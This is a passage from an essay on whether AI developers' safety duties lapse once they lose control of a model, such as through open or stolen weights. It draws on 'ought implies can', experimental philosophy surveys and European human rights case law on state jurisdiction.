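| Duty falls as control rises: D = 1 − c/2 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Control never brings a duty: D = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Somebody who wants the top row has to argue for it on other grounds.

The bottom row shows that ability alone doesn't create a duty. Vranas agrees with White, a critic of the principle, that what makes something a duty, such as a promise, usually differs from what makes it possible, such as strong arms. The outside researcher who found Larch's flaw can post a warning as easily as the developer can, but few people would say that the researcher owes Larch's users as much as the developer, who made and released the model.

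Treating control as a single number is also misleading, because the principle applies to one action at a time. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers has no duty to save both, but still has a full duty to save one. In the earlier example, Larch's developer ran 30% of all use on its own service. It can have a full duty to repair the copies that carry that 30%, rather than 30% of a duty to repair Larch. So as a developer loses means of control, the principle by itself may reduce the number of its duties, but it doesn't weaken those that remain.

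Cost could help somewhat because, unlike possibility, it comes in degrees. Kühler regards "ought implies can" as the extreme case of a more general question about how much morality may reasonably demand. Impossible acts are at one end of a range that also includes ruinous, expensive and mildly annoying ones. A duty to take a precaution very plausibly weakens as the precaution gets more expensive compared with the harm it would prevent. But developers with more control don't reliably face lower costs. Posting a warning about open weights is cheap, while switching off a hosted model for a week may be extremely expensive. Scaling duties to cost would therefore sometimes require less of the developer with more control.

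A better argument appeals to fairness. It seems unfair to hold a developer to results that depend on other people's choices, which is a good reason to require it to publish a fix rather than ensure that everyone installs it. But this changes what the duty covers without making it less demanding. Fairness is less convincing as a general argument for lighter duties, because the people whose passwords leak also have a claim to fair treatment, as does a competitor that pays to keep control of its model and would owe more as a result.

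Most people who say that responsibility should follow control probably mean that the party best placed to prevent a harm should prevent it. This is a sensible way to divide work, but it doesn't follow from "ought implies can", which only exempts people who can't act. If several pedestrians witness a mugging and any of them could call the police, the principle doesn't determine which of them should.

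Which party is best placed also depends on what the others can do. If a third-party host becomes able to fix Larch more cheaply than the developer can, the developer's share of the work falls, although its own control hasn't changed. The premise takes for granted that somebody has to prevent the harm, and it needs a backup for when the best-placed party does nothing. So it works fairly well as a rule for assigning tasks, but it is a weak argument about how much developers owe in the first place.

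### What the developer owes on day 60

The developer of an open-weight Larch can't recall every downloaded copy. It has the skill but not the opportunity, because the copies are on machines it can't reach. A duty to recall them all therefore lapses, at least as a guide to action. But the developer can still post a warning that same day, write to the hosts it can identify, and publish corrected weights on day 67, so its inability to recall the copies doesn't excuse keeping quiet.

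Poor odds don't cancel a duty either. The chess player can beat an opponent who usually beats her, and the developer can publish a warning that most private users will ignore. But the developer needn't attempt a recall that cannot work. Gardner notes that having a reason to do something doesn't give you a reason to try when trying would be futile.

The recall duty may also come back. Vranas describes a debtor who is robbed ten minutes before a loan is due and then has to repay as soon as possible after the deadline. Suppose that on day 75 a large host offers to install the correction on every copy it runs. The developer can now arrange a repair that it couldn't arrange on day 60, so its earlier inability no longer excuses it. A court or regulator that accepts a plea of inability should record what the developer couldn't do and when.

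The developer of the fine-tuning service may be unable to correct all 400 customer versions by day 61, but it can switch them off at once and correct them over the following weeks. Being unable to finish by day 61 is a reason to extend the deadline, but it doesn't cancel the duty.

A developer's inability to act after release also leaves room for a conditional rule, such as "if you publish the weights, you must repair every copy when a serious flaw appears". Vranas (2018) considers a duty to vaccinate someone tomorrow if you synthesize a vaccine today. You may be unable to vaccinate anyone tomorrow because you can't make the vaccine, but Vranas argues that it only has to be possible to avoid breaking the rule. You can do that by not making the vaccine. Before day 0, Larch's developer could likewise obey the repair rule by keeping the weights to itself. An objection to such a law therefore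 needs more than the fact that publishers can't patch other people's copies, such as the point that the law would in practice ban open weights. By day 60, a developer that has published the weights can no longer comply, and the rule doesn't help it decide what to do about the flaw.

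## Judging a developer that gave up control by choice

Larch's developer can't repair other people's copies on day 60 because it published the weights on day 0, knowing that it could never take them back. Inability seems a much weaker excuse when you caused it yourself. In 1984 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used a case of this kind against "ought implies can." At noon, Adams promises to meet Brown at 6 pm. At 5 pm, he knowingly makes that impossible by going to a movie he wants to see, at a theater 65 minutes from the meeting place. If inability cancels duties, his duty to meet Brown ended then, and it seems that people can escape their duties by making them impossible to perform.

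### What Adams owes Brown

Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Adams still ought to meet Brown at 6 pm, even while he is sitting in the theater. He later told Duke's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that many people find this unfair, "but I think that's the way morality is" (*Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle*, 2016). Bradley agrees about cases like Adams's when people use "ought" to assign blame. Bradley's argument relies on the principle that if an act foreseeably causes a second event, which foreseeably causes a third, the agent is responsible for both events. Going to the movie makes Adams unable to meet Brown, which causes him to miss the appointment, so he is responsible for missing it.

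If the duty survives in this way, Larch's developer has a duty on day 60 to repair every copy, because it could have kept the power to do so. Whatever it did next, it would remain in breach as long as anyone held an unrepaired copy, possibly forever.

Others would say that the duty to meet Brown ends at 5 pm but that Adams did wrong by going to the movie. Kühler discusses a speaker who has to present a paper next week and deliberately doesn't prepare it. The speaker has a duty to prepare this week, can do so, and is already failing to. On this view, a judge should ask whether Larch's developer should have published on day 0, given what it knew then. Luck doesn't affect the answer, so two developers who publish equally risky models with equal care acted equally well or badly, even if only one model turns out to have a flaw.

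Publishing weights is like Adams going to the movie only if the developer already had a duty to remain able to repair or withdraw the model. Adams had to stay within reach of Brown because he had promised to meet him, just as Kühler's speaker has to prepare only because of the duty to present. A developer that assured a regulator it could always withdraw Larch, and then published the weights, is clearly in Adams's position. Most developers have made no such promise, so a duty to keep control would have to come from the danger to other people, and its strength would depend on how dangerous the model is. Dog owners similarly shouldn't let go of the leash, even though they never promised passers-by anything.

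Other duties may replace the impossible one, but they can't be the whole answer. Adams should call Brown, apologize and make up for the wasted evening. Larch's developer should warn people, publish corrected weights, help the third-party hosts install them and perhaps compensate people who lose money. If these duties were the whole answer, Adams could skip any appointment and make up for it afterward, and a developer could publish anything as long as it was ready to post a warning.

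It works much better combined with the view that the earlier act was wrong. Adams did wrong at 5 pm, and at 5:05 he owes Brown a call. That explains most of what is troubling about the example without requiring Adams to do something he no longer can. But it doesn't count his failure to arrive at 6 pm, when Brown is waiting, as a further wrong. This could matter to a regulator, because a fine for each day that copies remain unrepaired makes sense only if the duty to repair them survives. Otherwise the regulator should impose one penalty for the decision to publish and another for any failure to warn.

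### Published weights and stolen weights

Suppose instead that Larch was a hosted model and thieves copied its weights on day 0 despite good security. On day 60 the developer can't repair those copies, just as it couldn't if it had published the weights, but it didn't choose to give up control.

| | Weights published | Weights stolen despite good security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The duty survives if the inability is the agent's own fault | Must repair every copy if publishing was a fault | Need not repair the stolen copies |
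| The duty lapses, but the earlier act may be wrong | Must answer for the decision to publish | Has no earlier wrong to answer for |
| Other duties replace it | Must warn, offer a fix and perhaps compensate | Must warn, but should not publish the fix |

The last row differs for a practical reason. Publishing corrected weights after a theft would give the model to everyone who didn't already have it, and the thieves may not want to install the correction.

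Many thefts would fall between these cases. A developer that left the weights on a badly protected server didn't choose to lose control but is still at fault for losing it. Conversely, if Adams misses Brown because he stopped to drive an injured cyclist to the hospital, he chose to make himself unable to keep the promise, but he did the right thing. So a developer that gave up control voluntarily didn't necessarily act wrongly, but it does have to give its reasons, which a victim of theft doesn't.

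### What people say about impossible duties

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument relies on readers agreeing with him about Adams. Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, tested whether ordinary people think a duty can outlast the ability to fulfill it. They ran eight online experiments, each with between 41 and 164 US residents. In the first, 80 people read that Walter had promised to pick up Brown from the airport but couldn't, because of either a serious car accident or depression. Participants then chose one of four statements, which differed in whether Walter was obligated to pick up Brown and whether he was able to. Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose the statement that Walter was obligated to pick up Brown but physically unable to.

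The result held when Buckwalter and Turri changed the story, the wording and the seriousness of the consequences. But people judged blame differently from obligation. When 79 people read the accident story, 85% of those asked about obligation said Walter had one, but 97% of those asked about blame said he wasn't to blame.

Another experiment, with 160 people, described a bystander whose legs are suddenly paralyzed and who sees a girl drowning. When asked about morality, 78% said that he was obligated to save her but unable to, while 74% said, when asked about the law, that he was neither obligated nor able. Ability can explain only a small part of this difference, because 61% said that even a healthy bystander had no legal obligation. The results are therefore weak evidence that people tie legal duties to ability more closely than moral ones.

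Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, argue that these answers don't mean what they seem to. In the airport story, the obligation comes before the accident, so they think people chose "obligated, but not able" because it best summarizes the two events. They gave the same story to 123 people with three sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able." The figure fell to 47.5% when the answer put the inability before the obligation. When the choice was between "obligated, even if not able" and "not obligated, because not able," only 5% said that Walter was obligated.

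In a second study, with 43 people, they used the original wording and then asked a follow-up question. Of the 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" and accepted that Walter was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident. Kurthy and colleagues then repeated four of the earlier stories, but made the inability more obvious, for example by paralyzing the bystander's whole body rather than his legs, and asked whether the person was *still* obligated.

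| Story | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: still has the duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airport promise after a car accident | 80% | Under 1% (1 of 127 people) |
| Paralyzed playground worker who sees broken glass | 88% for "duty," 98% for "ought" | 14% |
| Lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| Paralyzed bystander who sees a girl drowning | 88% | 27% |

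Rewording the question changed the answers so much that there is good reason to distrust the 2015 percentages. The new wording may also have influenced people's answers a little, although Kurthy and colleagues checked this in the playground story by leaving out "because" and "even if," and got nearly the same result. In the comments, the one person who thought Walter was still obligated to go to the airport wrote that he should send notice and appoint a substitute. Some of those who thought the playground worker was still obligated wrote that he should warn the children. These people seem to have had replacement duties in mind.

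Bad luck prevented all of these people from acting, so they resemble a developer whose weights were stolen. For a developer that publishes its weights, the more relevant study is Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*. A companion article, *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), describes the experiments. In the first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, he leaves on time but his car breaks down. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown and stays home until 11:45. Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet Brown at noon.

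When the car broke down, 68% denied that Adams still ought to be there. When he stayed home on purpose, 60% said he still ought to be there. One participant wrote that "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to."

A second experiment, with 195 participants, used only a breakdown story. People's ratings of whether Adams ought to keep his promise rose with how much they blamed him, but not with whether they thought he could keep it. A third experiment varied both fault and moral obligation, comparing promises with mere wishes. Participants judged that someone ought to do the impossible only when the person had a moral obligation and was to blame for being unable to meet it. Even then, only half of them did, according to Kurthy and colleagues. When Kurthy and colleagues reanalyzed the data from that experiment, looking only at participants who disagreed that the person could act, "ought"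 ratings did rise with ratings of ability, so the finding that only blame matters is not very secure.

Another reply looks more damaging. Hannon (2018), in *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, gave people the story in which Adams stays home. Cohen (2017), in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, reports that 70% agreed he still ought to meet Brown, slightly more than in the original. When Hannon asked what they meant, 58% of those who had agreed chose the explanation that Adams ought to have met Brown because he should have left earlier. That leaves about 29% of all participants (42% of 70%) who could have meant that he had a duty to do the impossible, and some of those may have chosen "neither." The largest group apparently thought Adams's mistake was staying home too long. If people reason about developers in the same way, they would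 criticize the decision to publish on day 0 rather than the failure to repair every copy on day 60.

Cohen suggests that blame also distorts the answers, because people who want to blame Adams look for a duty he broke and say yes to the nearest one they are offered. Henne and colleagues had already considered a simpler objection, that participants misread or forgot the story. They saw no evidence of such errors, and the results held even though everyone read both versions. This is a fair answer, but it does little against Hannon's result, because people can understand a story and still take "ought" to refer to the time before the inability began.

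### What a survey can show about a duty

Many philosophers claim that "ought" implies "can" by its meaning, just as "bachelor" implies "male". Henne and colleagues explain why surveys can test this claim. If it is true, competent speakers should refuse to say that Adams ought to do what they know he can't, just as they should refuse to call Pat a bachelor if they know Pat isn't male. If many of them say it anyway, that is evidence against the claim.

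This test is reasonable, but it addresses only a claim about what words mean. Henne and colleagues acknowledge that some arguments for the principle don't depend on meaning, such as the argument that deliberating about the impossible makes no sense, but they think those arguments fail for other reasons. Turri, who helped run the 2015 experiments, later proposed in *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* that "ought" has more than one function. In his view, what people ought to do can in one respect exceed what they are able to do, but there is no point in encouraging them to do what they can't. If so, both camps could have measured something real.

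A majority could also be wrong about what Adams owes Brown. And these participants were judging friends who miss lunch, which is very different from judging a company that publishes software used by millions of strangers. The surveys are a safer guide to what people will accept. A developer that says it can't meet a safety duty because it published its weights should expect less sympathy than one whose weights were stolen, and a rule that treats the two alike will probably strike many people as unjust. Kurthy and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the inability isn't self-imposed.

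### The incentive to give up control

A rule-maker has a reason to care how a developer lost control even if philosophers never settle what Adams owes Brown. If duties end whenever control does, developers can save money by giving it up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Larch could do harm worth 50. To host it, the developer spends 10 on oversight, which prevents 40 of the harm. The developer is liable for the remaining 10, so hosting costs it 20 in total. If the developer releases the weights openly, nobody oversees the copies, and all 50 of the harm occurs.

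| | Hosted | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of oversight | 10 | 0 |
| Harm that still occurs | 10 | 50 |
| Developer's cost if duties end with control | 20 | 0 |
| Developer's cost if it answers for harm foreseeable at release | 20 | 50 |

If a developer's duties end when it gives up control, it saves 20 by publishing, and the public suffers an extra 40 in harm. The developer therefore pays least when it does the least to protect people. Real developers also earn money from hosting, so the saving wouldn't persuade all of them to publish, but it still gives them a reason to choose the more harmful option.

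Hosts have the same incentive to give up control, and it applies to each means of control separately. For example, if a host must act on misuse it can see in its logs but has no duty to keep logs, it can escape the duty to act by deleting them.

An obvious remedy is to hold the developer responsible for any harm that was foreseeable when it published. Publishing Larch then costs the developer 50 and hosting costs it 20, so it hosts. On the figures so far, hosting is also better for everyone else.

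But these figures leave out any good the open weights do. Suppose that other people gain 35 from being able to study Larch, adapt it and run it themselves. The net cost to society is then 50 − 35 = 15 for open weights and 10 + 10 = 20 for hosting. Publishing is now better for society by 5, but the developer still hosts because it compares its own costs of 50 and 20. Holding it responsible for all the foreseeable harm has deterred a release worth making. The developer would publish only if it could collect more than 30 of the 35 for itself, which is hard to do when it gives the weights away.

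Ending duties with control gives the better result in this example, but only by luck, because that rule leads the developer to publish whatever the public benefit is. With these figures, publishing is worthwhile only when the benefit exceeds 30. If the benefit were 5, the developer would still publish, and society would lose 45 instead of 20. The other rule leads the developer to host unless it can keep most of the benefit for itself.

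A rule-maker could instead hold the developer responsible for the harm only if publishing was unreasonable, given both the harm and the benefit. With a benefit of 35, the developer would owe nothing for publishing, so it would publish. With a benefit of 5, it would owe 50 if it published, so it would host instead. This fits well with the view that Adams did wrong by going to the movie but would have done no wrong by helping the cyclist.

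This approach requires difficult judgments from courts and regulators. If a developer expects a court to value the benefit at 25 when it is 35, the developer will host the model instead of publishing it, and the public will lose a good release. Someone also has to estimate the harm before it happens, which makes testing before release more important. When publishing is reasonable, the victims still suffer the harm of 50 while other people enjoy the benefit of 35. If the public wants that benefit, it could compensate the victims from a common fund, but the incentive argument alone is not a reason to do so.

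The release also may not cause all of the harm that people do with the model. If criminals could do most of the same damage with an open-weight model that is already available, publishing Larch adds much less than 50. A developer should be able to make this argument, but it should have to provide evidence. Otherwise, every developer in a group of similar companies could point to the others, and together they might cause harm that none of them has to answer for.

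### Reasons for giving up control

The invented benefit of 35 stands for several real advantages, and some of them exist only because the developer has lost control.

Users gain independence from the developer. A hospital that runs Larch on its own machines doesn't have to send it patients' records, and can test one version thoroughly and keep using it. When an update makes a hosted model worse, as with GPT-4o in April 2025, customers have to wait for the developer to reverse it.

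Outsiders can also examine the model without asking permission. They can run tests that might embarrass the developer, study the model's weights as well as its answers, and repeat one another's results on exactly the same model. A host can offer researchers similar access, but it chooses who gets that access and can withdraw it.

A broader worry is that if a few companies control all of the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. A government that wants to cut off a newspaper or a political opponent then has only a few companies to pressure. The controls that let a developer stop a criminal would work just as well against a journalist. A developer that gives up those controls prevents its future managers, and anyone who buys the company, from misusing them. Publishing weights doesn't remove every advantage of size, though, since running the largest models still takes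 expensive hardware.

A developer may also give up control to grant users permission that nobody can revoke. Suppose the hospital wants to spend a year building a system around Larch. A developer can promise not to withdraw the model, but it may go bankrupt, change its mind or receive a government order. Once the hospital has the weights and a lasting right to use them, it doesn't need to trust the promise. Similarly, parents who put money into an irrevocable trust for a child make themselves unable to take it back, which is why the child can count on it. It would be odd to say that this alone wrongs anyone. Adams's trip to the movies has no such purpose, so he is a poor model for developers who publish to give users this security.

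Some of these benefits are available without publishing weights. A host can keep old versions running for years, sign contracts that require long notice before it withdraws a model, and let independent researchers study the model on site. A developer that cites scrutiny as its reason for publishing should explain why such access wouldn't have been enough. Irrevocable permission is the hardest benefit to provide without publishing weights, and also the most dangerous, because the developer can't revoke a criminal's access either.

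Who bears the risk also matters. When someone sells a used car, the buyer takes over maintaining the brakes. The seller has given up control by choice, and few people would object if the seller disclosed any known faults. The hospital that downloads Larch is in roughly the buyer's position. It gains independence and takes on some of the work of keeping its copy safe, so it has limited grounds for complaint if it ignores a warning about the password flaw. But if Larch also helped criminals write ransomware, their victims would be like a pedestrian hit by the car. They never agreed to the sale, and the buyer's independence doesn't answer their complaint.

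## How human rights law separates duties to respect from duties to secure

Human rights law separates a state's duty to respect rights from its duty to secure them. The duty to respect forbids a state from violating rights by its own acts, for example by torturing a prisoner. The duty to secure requires a state to take active steps to protect people, including from third parties, for example by policing the streets and prosecuting murderers. Lawyers often call these negative and positive obligations.

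The difference matters most when a state lacks control. States have bombed cities they didn't govern, occupied other countries and lost parts of their own territory to rebels, and the people affected have asked courts what those states owed them. States differ from AI developers in many ways, but the courts had to decide what to require of a party that could do some things and not others, and they have answered in several ways.

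### Two treaties and the word "jurisdiction"

Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires member states to "secure to everyone within their jurisdiction" the rights that the Convention lists. Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires each state "to respect and to ensure" the Covenant's rights to all individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". "Ensure" here means much the same as "secure". In *Human Rights Treaties and Foreign Surveillance*, Marko Milanovic (2015) points out that the Covenant's text names both duties, while Article 1 of the Convention uses the word "respect" only in its heading.

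A state owes a person nothing under the treaty unless that person is within its jurisdiction, so a court must settle jurisdiction before it can ask whether the state behaved well. Jurisdiction here depends mostly on facts, though the word often means a state's legal power to make and enforce laws. Milanović and Papić explain in *The applicability of the ECHR in contested territories* that the European Court of Human Rights, which decides cases under the Convention, has understood jurisdiction in two ways. On the spatial reading, a state has jurisdiction over people in an area it effectively controls. On the personal reading, it has jurisdiction over people under the authority or control of its agents, such as someone its soldiers detain abroad.

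The European Court of Human Rights presumes that a state controls all of its own territory, and a state can't escape this presumption by pointing to its internal arrangements. In *Assanidze v. Georgia* (2004), the authorities of an autonomous region kept a man in prison after Georgia's Supreme Court had ordered his release. The court still held Georgia responsible. The region's considerable autonomy did not reduce the country's duties to people there.

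### Milanovic's model

The personal reading has no obvious limit. If soldiers bring a man within their state's jurisdiction by arresting him abroad, it would be strange if killing him didn't do the same, since killing is at least as complete an exercise of power. But if killing him with a drone counts, it is hard to see why destroying his house or reading his emails shouldn't. Milanovic argues that every attempt to limit this reading is arbitrary, and that without a limit the treaties would cover anything a state does to anyone in the world.

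Milanovic's solution is to attach the jurisdiction threshold only to the duty to secure rights, which in effect applies "ought implies can" to each duty separately. The duty to respect rights would have no territorial limit, because states can always comply with it by controlling their own soldiers, police and officials, wherever these people are. The duty to secure rights would depend on effective control of an area, because in nearly all situations a state needs such control to protect the people there. For example, Britain can stop its own spies from reading a Brazilian's emails without governing Brazil, but it would need police officers and courts in Brazil to protect the same person from burglars.

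Under Milanovic's model, an unlimited duty to respect could still allow foreign surveillance, but a government would always have to justify it. A court would ask whether the law provided for the surveillance, whether it had a legitimate aim and whether it was proportionate to that aim. The government could no longer avoid giving its reasons by replying that the person lived abroad.

The texts fit the model only loosely. Milanovic notes that Article 1 of the Convention applies the word "jurisdiction" only to securing rights, and that one can read the Covenant as applying it only to the duty to ensure them. This reading works reasonably well for the Covenant, which names both duties, but in the Convention a separate duty to respect has to be inferred from the text's silence. A stricter reader could say that Article 1 only obliges states to secure rights within their jurisdiction, and so creates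 no separate duty to respect them elsewhere. The practical argument for the model is stronger, because a state can restrain its own agents without controlling anyone else's territory.

This is Milanovic's proposal, and courts have not adopted it. He argues that judges should interpret the treaties this way, without claiming that they already do, and he doesn't think the model is perfect. He expects the spatial and personal readings to move toward it over time. A US State Department document that he cites also separates the two duties, but it would limit even the duty to respect to people under a state's authority and control. That brings back the problem of deciding whether a man targeted by a drone is under anyone's control.

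### All the rights or none

The court faced this problem early, in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others*. On 23 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile hit the Serbian state broadcaster's building in Belgrade, killing sixteen people and seriously injuring another sixteen. Five relatives of the dead and one survivor brought the case against the NATO members that had joined the Convention.

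Rick Lawson, who drafted the applicants' argument on jurisdiction, recounts it in Völkerrechtsblog's *Into the Desert*. The applicants proposed a sliding scale, on which a state must secure a person's rights to the extent that it controls that person's situation. A state that fires a missile controls very little on the ground, but it can at least refrain from killing people. The applicants didn't claim that NATO also owed the people of Belgrade schools, fair trials and everything else in the Convention.

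In 2001 the court unanimously rejected the case. It found nothing in Article 1 to support the idea that the duty to secure rights could be "divided and tailored" to fit what a state was doing abroad, which left a choice between every Convention right and none. NATO controlled the airspace but had no troops on the ground, so it didn't effectively control the area, and the victims had no rights against it under the Convention.

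Lawson, who was on the losing side, objects that the court described the claim as one about a positive duty to protect people, when the applicants had only wanted NATO to leave them alone. His criticism doesn't depend on which side one takes, since a state can avoid bombing Belgrade without controlling it. Under Milanovic's model, the court would have had to decide whether the broadcaster was a legitimate target, and NATO might still have won.

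### Duties in territory a state has lost

*Banković* concerned states acting abroad, but the approach to states acting within their own territory had been just as binary. In 1991 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, rejected a case against Cyprus over the acts of Turkish Cypriot authorities in the north of the island. The Commission found that Cyprus was not responsible because Turkish forces had kept it from exercising its jurisdiction there since 1974.

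The court changed course in *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004). Milanović and Papić describe this case in detail, along with the others about lost territory. Four Moldovan nationals complained of illegal arrest, detention and ill-treatment in Transdniestria, a region in eastern Moldova. Separatists had fought off Moldova's forces there in 1991 and 1992, with Russian support, and had run the region ever since. Moldova still dealt with them on a few matters, such as customs stamps.

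The court accepted that Moldova had no effective control over Transdniestria, but held that it still had jurisdiction there in a reduced form. Moldova had to take whatever diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures were in its power and lawful under international law to try to re-establish control over the region and secure the rights of the four prisoners. The court found that Moldova had done enough to try to regain control, but that it had breached its duty to the prisoners after 2001 by failing to raise their case in its talks on settling the conflict and taking no other steps for them. Russia owed the four men the full set of rights because the separatists were at the very least under its "decisive influence".

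This was a sensible result for the prisoners, because Moldova was already negotiating and could raise their cases without using force. But it fits poorly with *Banković*. Only three years earlier, the court had refused to divide and tailor the duties of states acting abroad, yet here it in effect did so for Moldova's duties at home.

### Dividing the rights after all

The European Court of Human Rights reconsidered its position on acts abroad in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011). After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Britain became an occupying power alongside the United States and took responsibility for security in the south-east. Six Iraqis complained that Britain had not properly investigated the deaths of their relatives in Basra between May and November 2003. Five of the victims died during British patrols or other security operations. One of these five, a woman, died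 in a gunfight between a patrol and unknown gunmen, and nobody knows which side shot her. The sixth victim, Baha Mousa, died after soldiers beat him in a British military prison.

Britain's highest court had accepted jurisdiction only over Baha Mousa, reasoning that a military prison resembles an embassy. The Strasbourg court found that all six had been within British jurisdiction because Britain had taken over some of a government's public powers, above all responsibility for security. It also found that Britain, through its soldiers, had exercised authority and control over the people who died in its security operations.

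The court also explained that a state that controls an area must secure the entire range of Convention rights there, while a state whose agents control a person must secure the rights "relevant to the situation of that individual". In that sense, the court wrote, rights could be "divided and tailored". It cited *Banković* but did not acknowledge that it had changed its position.

*Al-Skeini* also shows that control can help determine whether a duty exists and then affect what it demands. Britain argued that it lacked full control of Iraq and had no power over its courts or laws, so an ordinary duty to investigate would be impossible to meet or disproportionate. The court accepted that violence can delay an investigation or force investigators to use less effective methods, but it still required "all reasonable steps" toward an effective and independent investigation.

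The applicants also argued that if jurisdiction required complete control, a state could use the disorder it had failed to prevent as proof that it owed nobody anything. Counting troops would similarly let a government avoid responsibility by sending too few. This resembles the worry that a party will give up control to escape the duties that come with it. The court looked at what Britain had taken on, which partly answers this worry. But Milanovic points out that a state that only bombed a country, without assuming public powers there, remained outside the Convention. A state that bombed a city and stayed away could therefore owe the city's residents less than one that sent in patrols to keep order.

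### When nobody else is responsible

In *Catan and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2012), the court again considered Transdniestria, where separatists were obstructing some schools' use of the Latin script. It confirmed that Moldova had a residual duty, because the region is recognised as Moldovan under international law. This time it found that Moldova had done what it could, and that Russia still had jurisdiction because of its influence over the separatists. Milanović and Papić think that if either state's duty helped the pupils, it was Russia's, but they don't know whether the judgment helped at all.

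Moldova's lighter duties were easier to accept because Russia had the full ones. In *Sargsyan v. Azerbaijan* (2015), no other state had full duties. The case concerned villagers who could not return to their home on the front line between Azerbaijan and the self-proclaimed Nagorno-Karabakh Republic. The village was in ruins and surrounded by mines, and no civilian could get in. Azerbaijan asked for the same reduced responsibility as Moldova.

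The court refused to lighten Azerbaijan's duties. No foreign army occupied the village and no separatist regime controlled it, so lighter duties would have left a "vacuum" in which nobody had to secure the residents' rights. Azerbaijan therefore had full responsibility, but the judges took the danger into account when deciding what this required. They found that Azerbaijan didn't have to let people return to an area with continuing military activity, but that it had failed in its duty to protect their property rights in some other way.

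Two years earlier, the court had accepted such a gap in *Azemi v. Serbia* (2013). The applicant had won an unlawful dismissal case in a municipal court in Kosovo in 2002, but nobody had enforced the judgment. The United Nations had administered Kosovo since 1999, and Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The court held that Serbia had no jurisdiction because it did not control or support Kosovo's institutions, "objective limitations" kept it from securing rights there, and the applicant had not named anything useful that it could do. Kosovo could not join the Convention because it was not a member of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind it.

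The two cases can fairly be distinguished by what each state could do. Azerbaijan could protect the villagers' property rights without letting them go home, whereas Serbia could hardly make a court in Kosovo enforce a judgment. But the court in *Sargsyan* relied mainly on the need to avoid a vacuum in rights protection, and by that reasoning *Azemi* should have gone the other way. Milanović and Papić suspect that the court mainly wanted to avoid ruling on whether Kosovo still belonged to Serbia.

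### Attacks without control of the ground

In 2021, the court widened the gap that *Banković* had left for military attacks. It held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during the five days of fighting in Georgia in August 2008. In the court's view, the "context of chaos" in which armies were fighting for territory ruled out both control of an area and control of individuals.

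In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), the European Court of Human Rights limited that reasoning to the case it came from. Areas held by Russian troops or Russian-backed separatists were straightforward, because Russia effectively controlled them. The harder issue was shelling and missile strikes on parts of Ukraine that Russia didn't control. The court found that Russia's attacks between 2014 and 2022 were too extensive and too carefully planned to count as chaos. Russia launched them to win and keep territory, and in doing so took on "a degree of responsibility" for the people they affected. It therefore exercised authority and control over those people, though "falling short of effective control" of the places where they lived. This meant it had to secure the rights relevant to their situation.

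France and the United Kingdom had intervened to oppose this step. They wanted jurisdiction to require control of territory or physical custody, and the United Kingdom warned that anything wider would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited review. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, welcomes the ruling for closing the loophole that *Georgia v. Russia (II)* had seemed to create, but the ruling closes only part of it. The court relied on the scale of the attacks, the planning behind them and the aim of seizing land, and it restated *Banković* without overruling it. The victims of a single airstrike by a state that is not trying to seize land may therefore still have no claim. Still, the court has come closer to the result Milanovic wanted for the duty to respect, though it did so by stretching the idea of control.

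The same judgment has an unusually clear example of both duties. In 2014 a missile from separatist-held eastern Ukraine brought down passenger flight MH17. The court found that Russia had broken its negative duty, because the missile launch was an unjustified use of force, and its positive duty, because Russia had not taken steps to reduce the danger that the missile launcher posed to civilian aircraft. Proof that a state broke one duty therefore doesn't make the other irrelevant.

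Russia could not avoid either duty by leaving the fighting to the separatists. They depended so completely on Russian military, political and economic support that the court treated them as part of the Russian state. Otherwise, it reasoned, states could escape their obligations by acting through groups that were independent only in name. The ruling concerns a state that kept power while appearing to give it up, so it doesn't establish what a state owes once it has actually given up that power.

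The most recent decision, *A.R. and Others v. Poland* (24 November 2026), went the other way. It concerned people whom Polish border guards stopped from crossing from Belarus at unauthorised places. Zaruchas (2026), in *A Passive Trap*, reports that the court limited its jurisdiction by describing the guards' conduct as merely passive and non-coercive, and that four judges dissented. Because the guards were Poland's own agents, Milanovic's threshold for the duty to respect would not have barred the applicants' claim. But they would still have had to show that blocking someone's path is an interference with their rights and not just a failure to help. Milanovic's model would settle many disputes about who controls a place but lead to more disputes about what counts as an act.

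### Influence as a basis for duties

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has held that what a duty requires can depend on a state's influence, rather than starting from its control of land or people. In *Bosnian Genocide*, a case that Bosnia brought against Serbia, the ICJ considered the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it. That duty applies beyond a state's borders, the court held, and what it requires depends on the state's "capacity to influence effectively the action of persons likely to commit" genocide. This capacity varies with, among other things, the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links to the main actors. Milanović and Papić use the case as an example of duties that follow ability.

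So a distant country with no ties to the killers has to do very little to prevent a genocide, while a neighbour that arms them has to do a great deal. A state can have this duty without governing the place where the killing happens. Genocide is an extreme case with its own treaty, though, so states may not have similar duties to prevent every wrong they could influence.

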